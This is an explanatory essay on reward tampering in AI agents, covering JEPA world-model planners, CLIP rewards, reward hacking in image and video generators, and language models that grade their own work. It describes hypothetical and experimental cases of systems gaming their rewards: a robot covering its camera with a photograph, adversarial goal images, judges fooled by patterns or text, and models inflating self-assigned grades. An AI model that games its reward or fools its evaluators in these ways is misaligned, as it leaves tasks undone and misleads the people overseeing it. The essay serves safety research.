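A JEPA has no decoder that reconstructs the image, so its encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

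An encoder can minimize this loss by mapping every image to the same vector, which makes prediction trivial but the latent states useless. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this collapse by freezing an encoder already trained on a large collection of images and training only the predictor. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trains its own encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, freezes it, and then trains a predictor on less than 62 hours of recorded robot-arm movements to produce the planner V-JEPA 2-AC. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains both networks together. Its system, LeWM, has a second loss term that pushes the encodings towards a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, which a constant encoding cannot match.

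An encoder can avoid collapse and still discard information. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), which uses LeWM's method, explains that the encoder keeps only what affects the next state. Like the consistency loss that EfficientZero adds to MuZero's training, LeWM's loss therefore allows one latent state to represent both a full jug and a photograph that never comes down.

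### Planning towards a picture

Once the model has learned, a user supplies a goal image and the planner works as follows:

1. Encode the current camera image and the goal image with the same encoder.
2. Draw random sequences of actions.
3. For each sequence, apply the predictor step by step to forecast the latent state at the end.
4. Score the sequence by the squared distance between that forecast and the goal's encoding, ‖ẑ − z_g‖².
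5. Keep the sequences that end nearest the goal, draw new ones that resemble them, and repeat.
6. Carry out the resulting plan, or the first part of it, then take a new image and plan again.

LeWM draws 300 action sequences per round and keeps the best 30. It runs 30 rounds on a block-pushing task and 10 on other tasks. It plans five steps ahead, with each step covering five actions, and carries out the whole plan before observing the scene again. In its timed tests, V-JEPA 2-AC planned only one movement ahead. It compared 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, which took about 16 seconds per movement.

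| System | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM (simulated) | cross a maze | 98% |
| | pass through a door in a wall | 96% |
| | reach with an arm | 92% |
| | push a T-shaped block into place (Push-T) | 90% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC (real arms) | reach | 100% |
| | grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% |
| | pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% |
| LeWM (simulated) | go from one room to another | 87% |
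| | reach with an arm | 86% |
| | push a T-shaped block into place (Push-T) | 96% |
| | move a cube | 74% |

The figures for LeWM come from a comparison in *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026), and small differences between them shouldn't be given much weight. In the same comparison, DINO-WM scored 74% on Push-T instead of 90%, possibly because Maes and colleagues' version of the test omits the robot's own position readings. A later study reproduced LeWM's 96% on the original set of episodes but measured 85 to 87% on others.

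The results for V-JEPA 2-AC are the most striking, because the robot arms were in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. A robot policy trained by imitation placed the cup in only 15% of trials and the box in 10%. But each figure for V-JEPA 2-AC comes from ten trials per laboratory, and the pick-and-place tasks needed two intermediate goal pictures as well as the final one. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

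Training without reward puts some other designs at a disadvantage. Zhou and colleagues trained DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on the same recordings with the rewards removed, and planned with the resulting models. DreamerV3 solved the two navigation tasks every time but solved Push-T only 30% of the time. TD-MPC2 scored 0% on all four tasks, probably because it relies on reward to learn good latent states.

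Success on Push-T means the block is actually near its target position and angle, so these rates are better evidence than a curve of latent reward, such as the one from RIG's physical pushing task. But the experimenters didn't give the robot anything like a photograph to hold up to its camera in any of these tasks.

### How close this comes to Hibbard's agent

Two of the five conditions are easier to meet because the world model is trained before the goal is set. The first is independent learning. LeWM trains on images and actions recorded from other policies, without rewards or task descriptions. Training ends before anyone asks for a full jug, so it cannot favour a model in which every jug looks full. The recordings still have to show what tampering does, and Maes and colleagues list the need for broad enough data as a limitation.

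Second, the evaluation is fixed, because the weights don't change during planning and one frozen encoder processes both the camera images and the goal. The goal vector therefore cannot drift as it could in RIG.

This protection lasts only as long as the model stays frozen. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the model with new experience, and *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) cites recent work that reports benefits from updating it during planning. Updating only the predictor would not change what the goal vector means. If the encoder also trained on the planner's own experience, the robot's behaviour would again help determine what its goal meant.

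JEPA planners resemble Hibbard's agent less closely in what their models represent. Hibbard's agent infers hidden variables from its whole history and computes utility from them. LeWM encodes one image at a time, and its predictor uses at most the last three encodings. V-JEPA 2-AC also encodes each frame separately, though its predictor can use earlier frames and actions.

A longer memory in the predictor would not be enough, because the target of every forecast is the encoding of a single image. Suppose the predictor inferred from earlier frames that the jug behind the photograph was empty. If the next image shows a full jug, the loss still penalizes any forecast that differs from that image's encoding. The predictor may use the information about the water internally, but it cannot express it in the one vector that the planner compares with the goal, so separation fails when the planner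 computes the cost.

Results from Maes and colleagues indicate how much a single image leaves out. They trained linear decoders to recover physical quantities from LeWM's latent states in the cube task. The recovered gripper position had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one, but the correlation for the speed of the arm's joints was only about 0.1. DINO-WM's larger encodings reached 0.76 for joint speed, so a still image can contain clues to things it doesn't directly show, although a perfectly placed photograph would contain no such clue about the water.

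### What the planner predicts for the photograph

Assume, for simplicity, that the latent state is one number, the apparent water level, with 0 for an empty jug and 1 for a full one. The tap takes ten steps to fill the jug, the photograph takes one step to put up, and the planner looks five steps ahead. If the recordings include photographs, an accurate predictor gives:

| Plan | Forecast after five steps | Cost |
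|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 0 | 1 |
| open the tap | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| put up the photograph | 1 | 0 |

The planner chooses the photograph. If it looked ten steps ahead, the tap and the photograph would be equally good, because the cost depends only on the final state and finishing early doesn't lower it. But if the tap fails one time in ten, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 0.9, which gives a cost of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The photograph always works, so it again has the lower cost.

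The outcome is harder to predict if the recordings contain no photographs. Every V-JEPA 2-AC action is a small change in the gripper's position, angle or grip, so placing a photograph requires no new kind of action, and the photograph is just another object on the table. The predictor will therefore produce some forecast for the movements that carry the photograph to the lens, and in this example the planner will choose them over the tap whenever the forecast is above 0.5.

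A weak predictor might wrongly forecast that the jug will still look empty, and the planner would then ignore the photograph only because of that error. The predictor might also wrongly forecast a full jug after a quite different movement. LeWM's search on Push-T compares 9,000 sequences for each plan, so it tends to find such errors, a form of model exploitation. New camera images correct the planner's starting point after such a failure, but the predictor is frozen and can make the same mistake again. Assran and colleagues reduce the risk by limiting each movement to about 13 centimetres, since larger ones are rare in the training data.

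A strong predictor might predict the photograph's effect without having seen one used this way. Internet video shows many objects passing in front of cameras, and a model trained on it could predict that a picture held against the lens will fill the view. More capable models would then be more likely to tamper. Current evidence on this kind of generalization is mixed. DINO-WM succeeded in 82% of trials when walls and doors were in new places, but in only 34% when it had to push objects with new shapes.

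Replanning causes a separate failure, which can happen even if the planner never predicted the photograph's effect. Suppose the photograph falls in front of the lens by accident. The planner encodes the new image as 1, so doing nothing now has a planning cost of 0, and it leaves the jug empty. A Dreamer agent could carry its earlier estimate of the water forward in its recurrent state, but LeWM keeps only a few encoded frames, and soon they all show the photograph.

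The accident might still be detected through "surprise", which Maes and colleagues measure as the gap between what the model forecast and what the camera then showed. When they made objects jump to random places, surprise rose sharply in all three environments they tested, while sudden changes of colour had a weaker and statistically insignificant effect. A jug that turned from empty to full in one step would probably raise surprise too, and a designer could program the robot to stop when that happened. But this check would miss a planner that chose the photograph because its model correctly predicted the image, since surprise rises only when the forecast is wrong.

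Encoding short clips instead of single images could restore some of the missing information. V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from clips of up to 64 frames, although V-JEPA 2-AC feeds it one frame at a time. If the goal were a clip of water rising in a jug, a clip of a hand lifting a photograph would no longer match it. But like the history-based reward that Everitt and colleagues analysed, a clip goal might not match a jug that the robot had filled in an unfamiliar way.

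### LeCun's fixed cost module

Yann LeCun, a co-author of the papers on all three planners, has proposed a more ambitious agent that doesn't need a goal picture. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes this agent, which combines a world model with a separate cost module. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the module outputs one number, the agent's level of "discomfort". One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and never learns. It covers such things as damage to the agent or violation of a built-in rule. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost.

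In slides from a talk by LeCun (2022), the cost module scores every predicted state along a plan, whereas LeWM scores only the last. By scoring every state, the jug robot's designer could penalize the moment when the edge of the photograph slides across the view, even though the final image looks perfect.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent's behaviour cannot drift in a bad direction as it learns. He has since argued that such agents would be controllable and safer by design, because they would act only by searching for actions that satisfy the objectives and safety rules people had built into them. There is a good case for this, since a cost separate from the model can be inspected and tested, and an agent that cannot alter it has no way to make its goal easier. Hard-wiring the cost therefore provides much of what fixed evaluation requires.

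Steven Byrnes accepts that the design might lead to controllable and even kind machines, but only if somebody first solves the hard technical problem of what to put into the intrinsic cost. He compares the intrinsic cost to innate human drives, such as aversion to pain or the appeal of sweet food. A drive to avoid damage is fairly easy to specify because a sensor can detect damage, but nobody knows how to write a similar specification for a drive to care about other people.

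Byrnes also sees a conflict between a cost that never changes and a model that keeps learning. If the cost module takes raw sensor data as input, the photograph satisfies it. If it uses the world model's latent variables instead, the fixed cost can stop matching those variables as the model learns, which is the problem Everitt and colleagues found with belief-based rewards.

DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC avoid this conflict by freezing the encoder, so Byrnes's second objection applies more to the agent LeCun proposes, which would keep learning, than to existing planners. Byrnes's first objection is harder to answer, because making a cost immutable preserves a bad cost as well as a good one. If the jug robot's cost depends on the apparent water level, the robot will keep accepting photographs. Its critic would learn to accept them too, because it trains on the values the intrinsic cost produces.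 Byrnes and LeCun disagree largely about how hard the intrinsic cost is to write, and the planners built so far offer little evidence on that, because they replace it with the distance to an encoded picture.

### Goal pictures that encode to the wrong place

Using an image as the goal assumes that the encoder will interpret it as a person would. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in LeWM. They altered the goal image to make the encoder place the target object somewhere else, keeping the changes too small for a person to notice. They ran each episode once with the original goal image and once with the altered one, leaving the model, planner and camera images unchanged.

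On Push-T, success fell from 87.0% to 32.3% over 300 episodes. Random changes of twice the size had no noticeable effect, so ordinary image noise doesn't explain the fall. When the planner instead received a goal image that visibly showed the block in the wrong place, success was 18.3%. The invisible alteration therefore reduced success by about four fifths as much as the visibly wrong goal did. Success also fell on LeWM's three other tasks. It fell least in the cube task, from 70.0% to 53.6%, partly because the cube started close enough to its goal in 73% of episodes.

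This is a failure of binding, even though the encoder is sensitive to the block. Bhosikar and colleagues found that moving the block by one pixel changed the latent state about three times as much as moving the agent by the same amount. The block's position and angle alone reproduced 99% of the squared latent distance between two scenes. For ordinary images, LeWM's goal therefore depends mainly on the right object, unlike the goals in *Skew-Fit*, which often depended on the arm. The altered picture also shows the block in the right place, but the planner heads for the wrong place because its goal is the encoder's representation of the picture, which reliably matches the picture only for ordinary images.

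The LeWM results show why a few test images cannot establish that Everitt and Hutter's ε is small. A designer who tested LeWM only with random noise would have concluded that small changes to an image hardly matter, but a deliberate search found some with large effects.

The experiment isn't an example of wireheading, because the planner did not alter its own goal. The experimenters had full access to the encoder and changed digital files, and a robot cannot easily reproduce those changes by moving objects in front of a camera. But a robot with write access to its own image files might satisfy its goal with an image in which a person would still see an empty jug.

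LeWM's surprise measure cannot detect an altered goal image, because the model never predicts that image and there is no prediction to compare it with. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest comparing the goal's encoding with that of the first camera image, or training the encoder to resist such alterations, but they tested neither defence.

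## CLIP: frozen image and text encoders as reward functions

A goal image of a full jug also shows details the user doesn't care about, such as the table, the lighting and often the robot's arm. *Skew-Fit* sometimes moved the arm into place but ignored the puck. The sentence "a jug full of water" leaves these details out, but to use it as a goal, a robot needs a way to compare words with camera images. CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI published in 2021, provides one. Researchers can use CLIP as a reward function without training it further, so nothing the robot does can change how CLIP scores an image.

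### Training on pictures and their captions

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes N pairs and computes the cosine similarity between every image vector and every text vector, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity of the N matching pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones.

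For each image, CLIP multiplies the N similarities by a learned scale and converts them into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the true text's probability. A second loss does the same for each text across the N images, and training minimizes the average of the two. Suppose a batch contains only a picture of a jug and a picture of a cat, with their captions. The jug picture has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the cat's. With the scale at its starting value of about 14, the true caption gets a probability of about 0.95, so the loss for the jug picture is small.

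This method is called contrastive training because a detail matters only if it helps tell the pairs in a batch apart. CLIP's batches hold 32,768 pairs, so the encoders must learn many distinctions. But a batch will rarely contain both a full jug and the same jug empty, so training may do little to separate the two pictures.

### From a sentence to a reward

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP as a reward for simulated robots. Let x be the encoding of the current camera image and g the encoding of the sentence, both scaled to length 1. The reward is their cosine similarity:

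r = x · g

For vectors of length 1, ‖x − g‖² = 2 − 2(x · g), so the image with the highest similarity is also the one nearest to g. The reward therefore has the same form as RIG's, with an encoded sentence in place of an encoded goal image.

Some of what x records has nothing to do with the task. Rocamonde and colleagues reduce its influence with a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot" for the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling". They call the method goal-baseline regularization:

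r = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(x) + (1 − α) · x − g‖²

proj(x) is the point nearest to x on the line through the baseline's encoding b and the goal's encoding g. With α = 0 the formula gives the cosine similarity, and with α = 1 the result depends only on x's position along the line.

For example, let g = (0.8, 0.6, 0) stand for "a jug full of water" and b = (0.8, −0.6, 0) for "a jug". They differ only in the second number. The third number reflects the lighting.

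| Camera image | Encoding x | Reward with α = 0 | Reward with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| full jug, dim light | (0.64, 0.48, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| half-full jug, good light | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The plain similarity cannot rank these two images, but the projection discards the lighting and scores the full jug higher. It would also discard the third number if that number recorded the visible edge of a photograph. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the line may not capture everything relevant, and found that most intermediate values of α worked better than 0 or 1.

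The main test used a simulated humanoid, with each task described in one sentence and α = 0. One person watched 100 attempts per task and counted each as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time.

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| hands on hips | 64% |
| standing on one leg, arms crossed | 0% each |

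Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the humanoid's round feet make it very hard or impossible to stand on one leg. Standing with hands on hips or arms crossed looks much like ordinary standing, and CLIP may not detect such a small difference.

The reward also depended on how realistic the images looked. Success at kneeling was 36% with the simulator's original colours, 91% with more realistic ones, and 100% after the researchers also moved the camera. Model size mattered even more: the humanoid learned nothing about kneeling with three smaller CLIP models, but reached 100% success with the largest one available. The rewards' agreement with human labels improved smoothly with size, so it would have been hard to predict from that agreement how large a model the policy needed to start learning.

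### The sentence and Hibbard's matching problem

Hibbard left open how an agent would match a text description of its goal to something it has learned. With CLIP, the designer describes the goal in a sentence, and the text encoder converts it to a vector using concepts learned in pretraining. The designer doesn't have to find the numbers in a network that represent a jug or collect labelled pictures of full jugs. The same sentence can apply to a jug the designer has never seen, and changing the goal only takes a new sentence.

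This improves on writing a utility function by hand in terms of neural activity. But CLIP finds the concept in images, not in a model of the world. Every full jug in its training data was a picture, and people normally caption a picture of a jug as if it were the jug. A photograph of a full jug therefore fits the description as well as a real full jug does. In terms of Hibbard's design, the description has matched the variable for what the camera shows.

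Better wording cannot solve this. The prompt "a real jug full of water, not a photograph" might help if the photograph's edge is visible, but if the photograph and the real jug produce identical images, CLIP gives both the same score for any prompt. To make the prompt refer to the water itself, someone would have to train a text encoder on the states of a world model with memory, using captions from a person who knew what was behind the photograph.

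### Reward models for robots since CLIP

Recent reward models for robots are mostly large vision-language models that take a video and an instruction and output a score. They have an advantage over CLIP in the jug example because a video of the whole attempt would show the robot lifting the photograph.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate such scores are. It tested 22 models on 2,831 videos of real robots, each with a human-checked grade from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). The best model, the paper's own RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.665 of a grade on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, by 0.906.

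Most recorded robot data show successes, so Lee and colleagues created examples of failure. They paired successful videos with instructions that the robot had not followed, and cut other videos short. When they trained their smaller model without these examples, its average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. A reward model trained on few failures is evidently poor at recognizing them, and the same should apply to tampering.

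They then used two of the models as the reward for training a real robot arm, and compared the results with a reward from a person:

| Reward during training | Average error in grades | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| a person | – | 75% | 90% |

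Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, but more accurate rewards also led to better policies in simulation, with a correlation of 0.83. The gap between RoboReward and the person shows that reward errors lower the success rate, but not whether the policy exploited those errors or merely learned more slowly.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) is a harder benchmark that evaluates models' scores throughout an attempt. It covers 35 tasks with 2,792 recorded attempts, including some in which the robot makes a mistake and then fails to correct it. A good score should rise while the robot works towards a correction and fall once the correction has visibly failed. Among models that received no examples of the tasks, Flora, which grades task completion, had the highest overall benchmark result, 53, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 48. LIV, which scores the similarity of image and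 text much as CLIP does, got 6. RoboReward 8B got 2, perhaps because it learned to grade finished attempts instead of following progress.

Even Flora scored only 16 on failure and recovery. Current models therefore often treat activity that looks like progress as real progress, and the photograph relies on a similar error. None of the benchmark's six kinds of recording shows a robot interfering with its camera, so how well these models would detect that is unknown.

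### What freezing secures and what it leaves

A frozen CLIP model satisfies fixed evaluation and independent learning, two of the five conditions for a protected goal. CLIP's training ended before the robot began acting, and the policy cannot retrain CLIP by putting up photographs.

Freezing CLIP also preserves its mistakes, and a policy trained to raise the score has unlimited time to find them. Suppose CLIP gives images of the full jug a score of 0.30 and images of the empty one 0.24. The photograph raises the empty jug's score by 0.06, so Everitt and Hutter's ε, the largest change that tampering can cause, is at least 0.06, which is the entire difference the robot is supposed to learn from.

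Adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to move a network's output, can make ε far larger. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, where every weight is either 0.0002 or −0.0002. If each pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.0008. If each pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,000 × 0.0002 × 0.01 = 0.3.

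Real encoders aren't linear, but Bhosikar and colleagues' attack on LeWM showed the same contrast between chosen and random changes. If ε is 0.3 for the jug robot, the limit of 2ε on the gain from tampering is 0.6. That is ten times the difference in reward between a full jug and an empty one, so the limit still holds but rules out almost nothing.

A pattern of this kind also gives the robot a stronger reason to tamper than the photograph does. The photograph can only equal the score of a real full jug, whereas the pattern would raise an empty jug's score from 0.24 to 0.54, higher than that of any real full jug, so a robot that had already filled the jug would still have a reason to tamper. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP learns to read text in images, so even a card with the words "a jug full of water" might raise the score.

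### What happens when a generator optimizes a fixed reward

The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from systems that generate images and videos. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

- HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's preferences between images
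- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the objects in the prompt
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image fits its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Training on each reward raised scores on that reward's own measure but often lowered scores on measures of other qualities. Training on HPS produced oversaturated colours, and its scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. All four rewards led to malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs.

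Hong and colleagues then tested whether existing reward models score malformed images lower. They assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one well-formed and one malformed image for the same prompt, and measured how often a reward model gave the well-formed image the higher score, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight existing models scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and HPS scored 0.53. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 of the pairs. These rewards therefore gave a generator little training signal against malformed objects.

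But training on HPS also raised Janus-Pro's realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.36 to 0.45. The score reached 0.58 when Hong and colleagues added a reward that they had built from about 200 example images to detect malformed objects. Optimizing a flawed reward can evidently improve a system in some ways while introducing defects the reward doesn't measure.

Exploitation can be much faster when the reward is computed in latent space. Many video generators start from random noise and remove it step by step, working on latent vectors that a decoder turns into video only at the end. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, trained such a generator against a fixed reward that scores the unfinished latent vectors directly. The reward reached about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos had begun to blur by update 15 and had collapsed by update 100. Adding an extra loss that ties the generator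 to real videos slowed this down:

| Updates | Average reward | Amount of motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 |

At update 500, the reward model gave the generator's latent vectors an average score of 0.753 and those of real videos only 0.554. Su and colleagues explain that the generator had moved outside the range of examples used to train the reward model. The reward model's scores there had never been corrected in training and no longer reflected quality.

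The reward in this experiment is easier to exploit than a CLIP reward for two reasons. The generator received the reward's gradient, which shows how to change each latent number to raise the score. The reward model also takes its features from the generator's own network, so each update to the generator changes the inputs to the supposedly fixed reward model. The same problem occurs when language models grade their own answers. A separate CLIP model has neither weakness when the robot learns by trial and error. But Hong and colleagues' generator learned by reinforcement learning from the scores of separate judge models and still exploited them.

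### Pixels and physical actions

An image generator controls every pixel that CLIP scores. A robot can change the image only by moving things in the world, so it could produce few of the precise patterns that make up an adversarial example. Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid had even less control over the image, because it couldn't reach its camera or bring in any object. It performed five tasks perfectly, which is good evidence that a frozen reward model can withstand optimization when the policy has little control over the image. For each task, the researchers evaluated the version of the policy with the highest CLIP reward, where exploitation should have been most visible. They left a proper study of robustness under optimization to future work.

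The jug robot is in between. It cannot set individual pixels, but it has a gripper, can reach the camera, and has a photograph that needs no precision to work. The generator studies are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a robot would find an exploit. They do show that a reward model's accuracy on existing examples poorly predicts its accuracy on the examples an optimizer will produce.

### Updating the judge

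A fixed reward model is unreliable on inputs unlike its training data, so one response is to keep training it on the policy's current outputs. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 in *The Image as Its Own Reward*. One version keeps the image encoder DINOv2 frozen and trains a small network on top of it to give high scores to a set of good reference images and low scores to the generator's latest images. The network's score is the generator's reward.

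Another version starts from PickScore, a reward model based on CLIP, and retrains its last two image layers only when the generator's images score higher on average than the reference images. Comparing scores this way is a useful check on any learned reward, since a policy that outscores good examples is probably exploiting an error in the reward. The check would have flagged Su and colleagues' experiment, where generated videos outscored real ones by about 0.2.

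Human raters preferred the DINOv2 version's images to the original generator's on aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons. With PickScore, they preferred images from the generator trained with the updated reward to those from Flow-GRPO, an established method with a fixed reward, in 70.0% of comparisons. The paper is inconsistent about whether the 70.0% refers to aesthetics or quality. The reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so the reward partly measures resemblance to that generator's output.

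Su and colleagues' method, CORE, also updates the reward model, and uses real videos to constrain both it and the generator. In each cycle, the reward model takes ten training steps on new samples, then the generator takes one. The reward model learns to score good real videos above both the generator's videos and poor real ones, so it cannot succeed just by recognizing which videos are real. Training stops pushing the generator's score up once it matches that of a real video for the same prompt, and another term keeps the generated video's features close to the real video's.

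These anchors appear to matter more than the updating. When Su and colleagues updated the reward without the last two anchors, motion rose to 83.7 by step 350, then fell to 16.7 by step 450 as the generator began producing nearly static videos. With all the anchors, motion was 86.7 at step 600. CORE averaged 84.1 over six quality measures, against 81.4 for the untrained generator, but the two runs with the same objective in the paper's appendix averaged only 81.0 and 81.4. The evidence that CORE avoids collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves the videos.

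Updating the reward model gives the policy some influence over it again, which freezing was meant to prevent. RIG had the same problem, and its encoder treated whatever the robot produced as normal data, so if the robot had often produced photographs, they would have come to count as normal too. Mao and colleagues' reward model instead treats the generator's output as negative examples, so the more often the generator uses a trick, the more negative examples of it the reward model is trained on. The goal is protected because the positive examples come from outside and the policy cannot alter them.

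A jug robot could use the same scheme, with recordings of people filling jugs as the positive examples. Its judge would soon learn to spot a crooked photograph. At first, the judge would also give low scores to real successes, because they also come from the robot, so CORE's rule of stopping at a tie seems important. If the photograph were perfect, a judge of single images would learn nothing, because the positive and negative examples would be identical.

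A judge given whole videos could learn to penalize lifting the photograph. Freezing the judge is better when the policy has few ways to affect the image and the judge's training data already covers most of what the policy can do. If the policy keeps reaching new situations, updating the judge is better, provided someone can supply examples whose outcome is certain.

### Ensembles and penalties

A designer can combine several judges instead of retraining one. Hong and colleagues found that HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier improvement than either alone, but the colours were still oversaturated and the objects malformed. An ensemble helps only where its members make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each accept 5% of fakes, and a fake has to pass both. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of fakes get through, and an agent that tries 100 different fakes has a 22% chance of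 getting at least one past both. If half of each judge's errors are shared, at least 2.5% get through and the chance rises to at least 92%.

CLIP models are likely to share errors. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* used several models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. OpenCLIP models are often trained on LAION-2B, whose two billion image–text pairs were filtered with OpenAI's original CLIP, according to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023). An image that misleads either the original CLIP or an OpenCLIP model may therefore well mislead the other.

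Adding a weak check to a reward can even increase exploitation. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer or refuse questions about images. With a reward that checked the answer, 25.5% of their smallest model's responses exploited the reward. When they added a check for keywords that describe the image, the share rose to 27.7%, because the model could earn the extra reward by mentioning things without looking at them. On chart questions, using a vision-language model to check the meaning of the evidence reduced exploitation.

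The other common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Usually the policy maximizes its expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far its action probabilities have moved from the initial ones. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

where π₀(a) is the action's initial probability and r(a) its reward. Suppose the jug robot initially does nothing 94.9% of the time, opens the tap 5% of the time and puts up the photograph 0.1% of the time. The average rewards are 0, 0.9 and 1.

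| β | Does nothing | Opens the tap | Puts up the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

A strong penalty prevents tampering but also prevents learning, and a weak one permits both. Mao and colleagues criticize such penalties in image generation for the same reason, and Su and colleagues conclude that a fixed latent reward leads either to rapid exploitation or to little effective optimization. An intermediate penalty works in this example because the photograph is rare at first and earns only slightly more reward than the tap. But the designer couldn't find that setting by watching the reward, which is highest in the last row, so someone would have to look in the jug.

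## Language models that grade their own work

A frozen judge such as CLIP stays the same however much the policy changes. But when a single network both acts and scores its own actions, training the policy can change the parameters that produce the reward. Some of the clearest experiments on this setup use language models that write an answer and then grade it. Their reward is a written grade, such as 0.9, not a distance between latent states. The experiments are still relevant to robots, because a policy and a latent reward that share an encoder have the same weakness.

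### When controlling the grade beats doing the task

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting give three conditions under which manipulating the reward is always better than working. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend on what the agent observes.

- Some manipulating action always brings a reward of 1.
- No task action brings an expected reward above a bound r_task, which is less than 1.
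- The manipulating action is available in every state.

An agent that manipulates at every step gets the highest possible return, 1/(1 − γ). An agent that takes one task action and then does whatever is best gets at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

1/(1 − γ) − r_task − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r_task

which is positive for every discount factor. With r_task = 0.9, manipulating is worth at least 0.1 more.

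The second condition is hard to meet. It fails once the jug is full and in plain view, because the robot then already earns a reward of 1. In that case, the proof gives no reason to expect the robot to use the photograph. The proof also describes the best policy, which training may never find.

A language model that grades itself fits the conditions better. Its action is a pair (y, g), where y is the text and g is a grade between 0 and 1. If the reward is g, the pair (y, 1) earns the maximum even when y is nonsense. The model only has to write a different number, which is easier than fetching a photograph as the jug robot must.

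### Grades against accuracy

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference text. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method.

| Arm | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
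|---|---|---|
| Control | no | external score |
| Honest | yes | external score |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade |

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade arm rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control arm, both were about 0.20.

The Honest arm shows how much inflation would have occurred without the incentive. On summaries, the average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 in the Honest arm and 0.92 in the Selfgrade arm, so the incentive accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. On film reviews, the gap was near zero or negative in the Honest arm and about 0.20 in the Selfgrade arm. Inflated grades did not always come with poor task performance, since Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

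Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed top grade is more attractive when the task is ambiguous. Their experiment covered only two fairly small models and three tasks, so it can't establish that.

### Two ways to raise the same reward

Let θ stand for all the network's parameters, π_θ(a) for the probability of action a, and r_θ(a) for the reward the same network gives it. Training maximizes J(θ), the average of r_θ(a) over the policy's actions. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give the gradient for cases like this, where θ affects both the distribution and the quantity being averaged:

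∇J = E[r_θ(a) ∇log π_θ(a)] + E[∇r_θ(a)]

The policy term, on the left, makes high-scoring actions more likely. The reward term, on the right, raises the scores of actions the policy already takes, without changing its behaviour. The usual policy-gradient formula has only the policy term because it applies when the reward does not depend explicitly on θ, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes.

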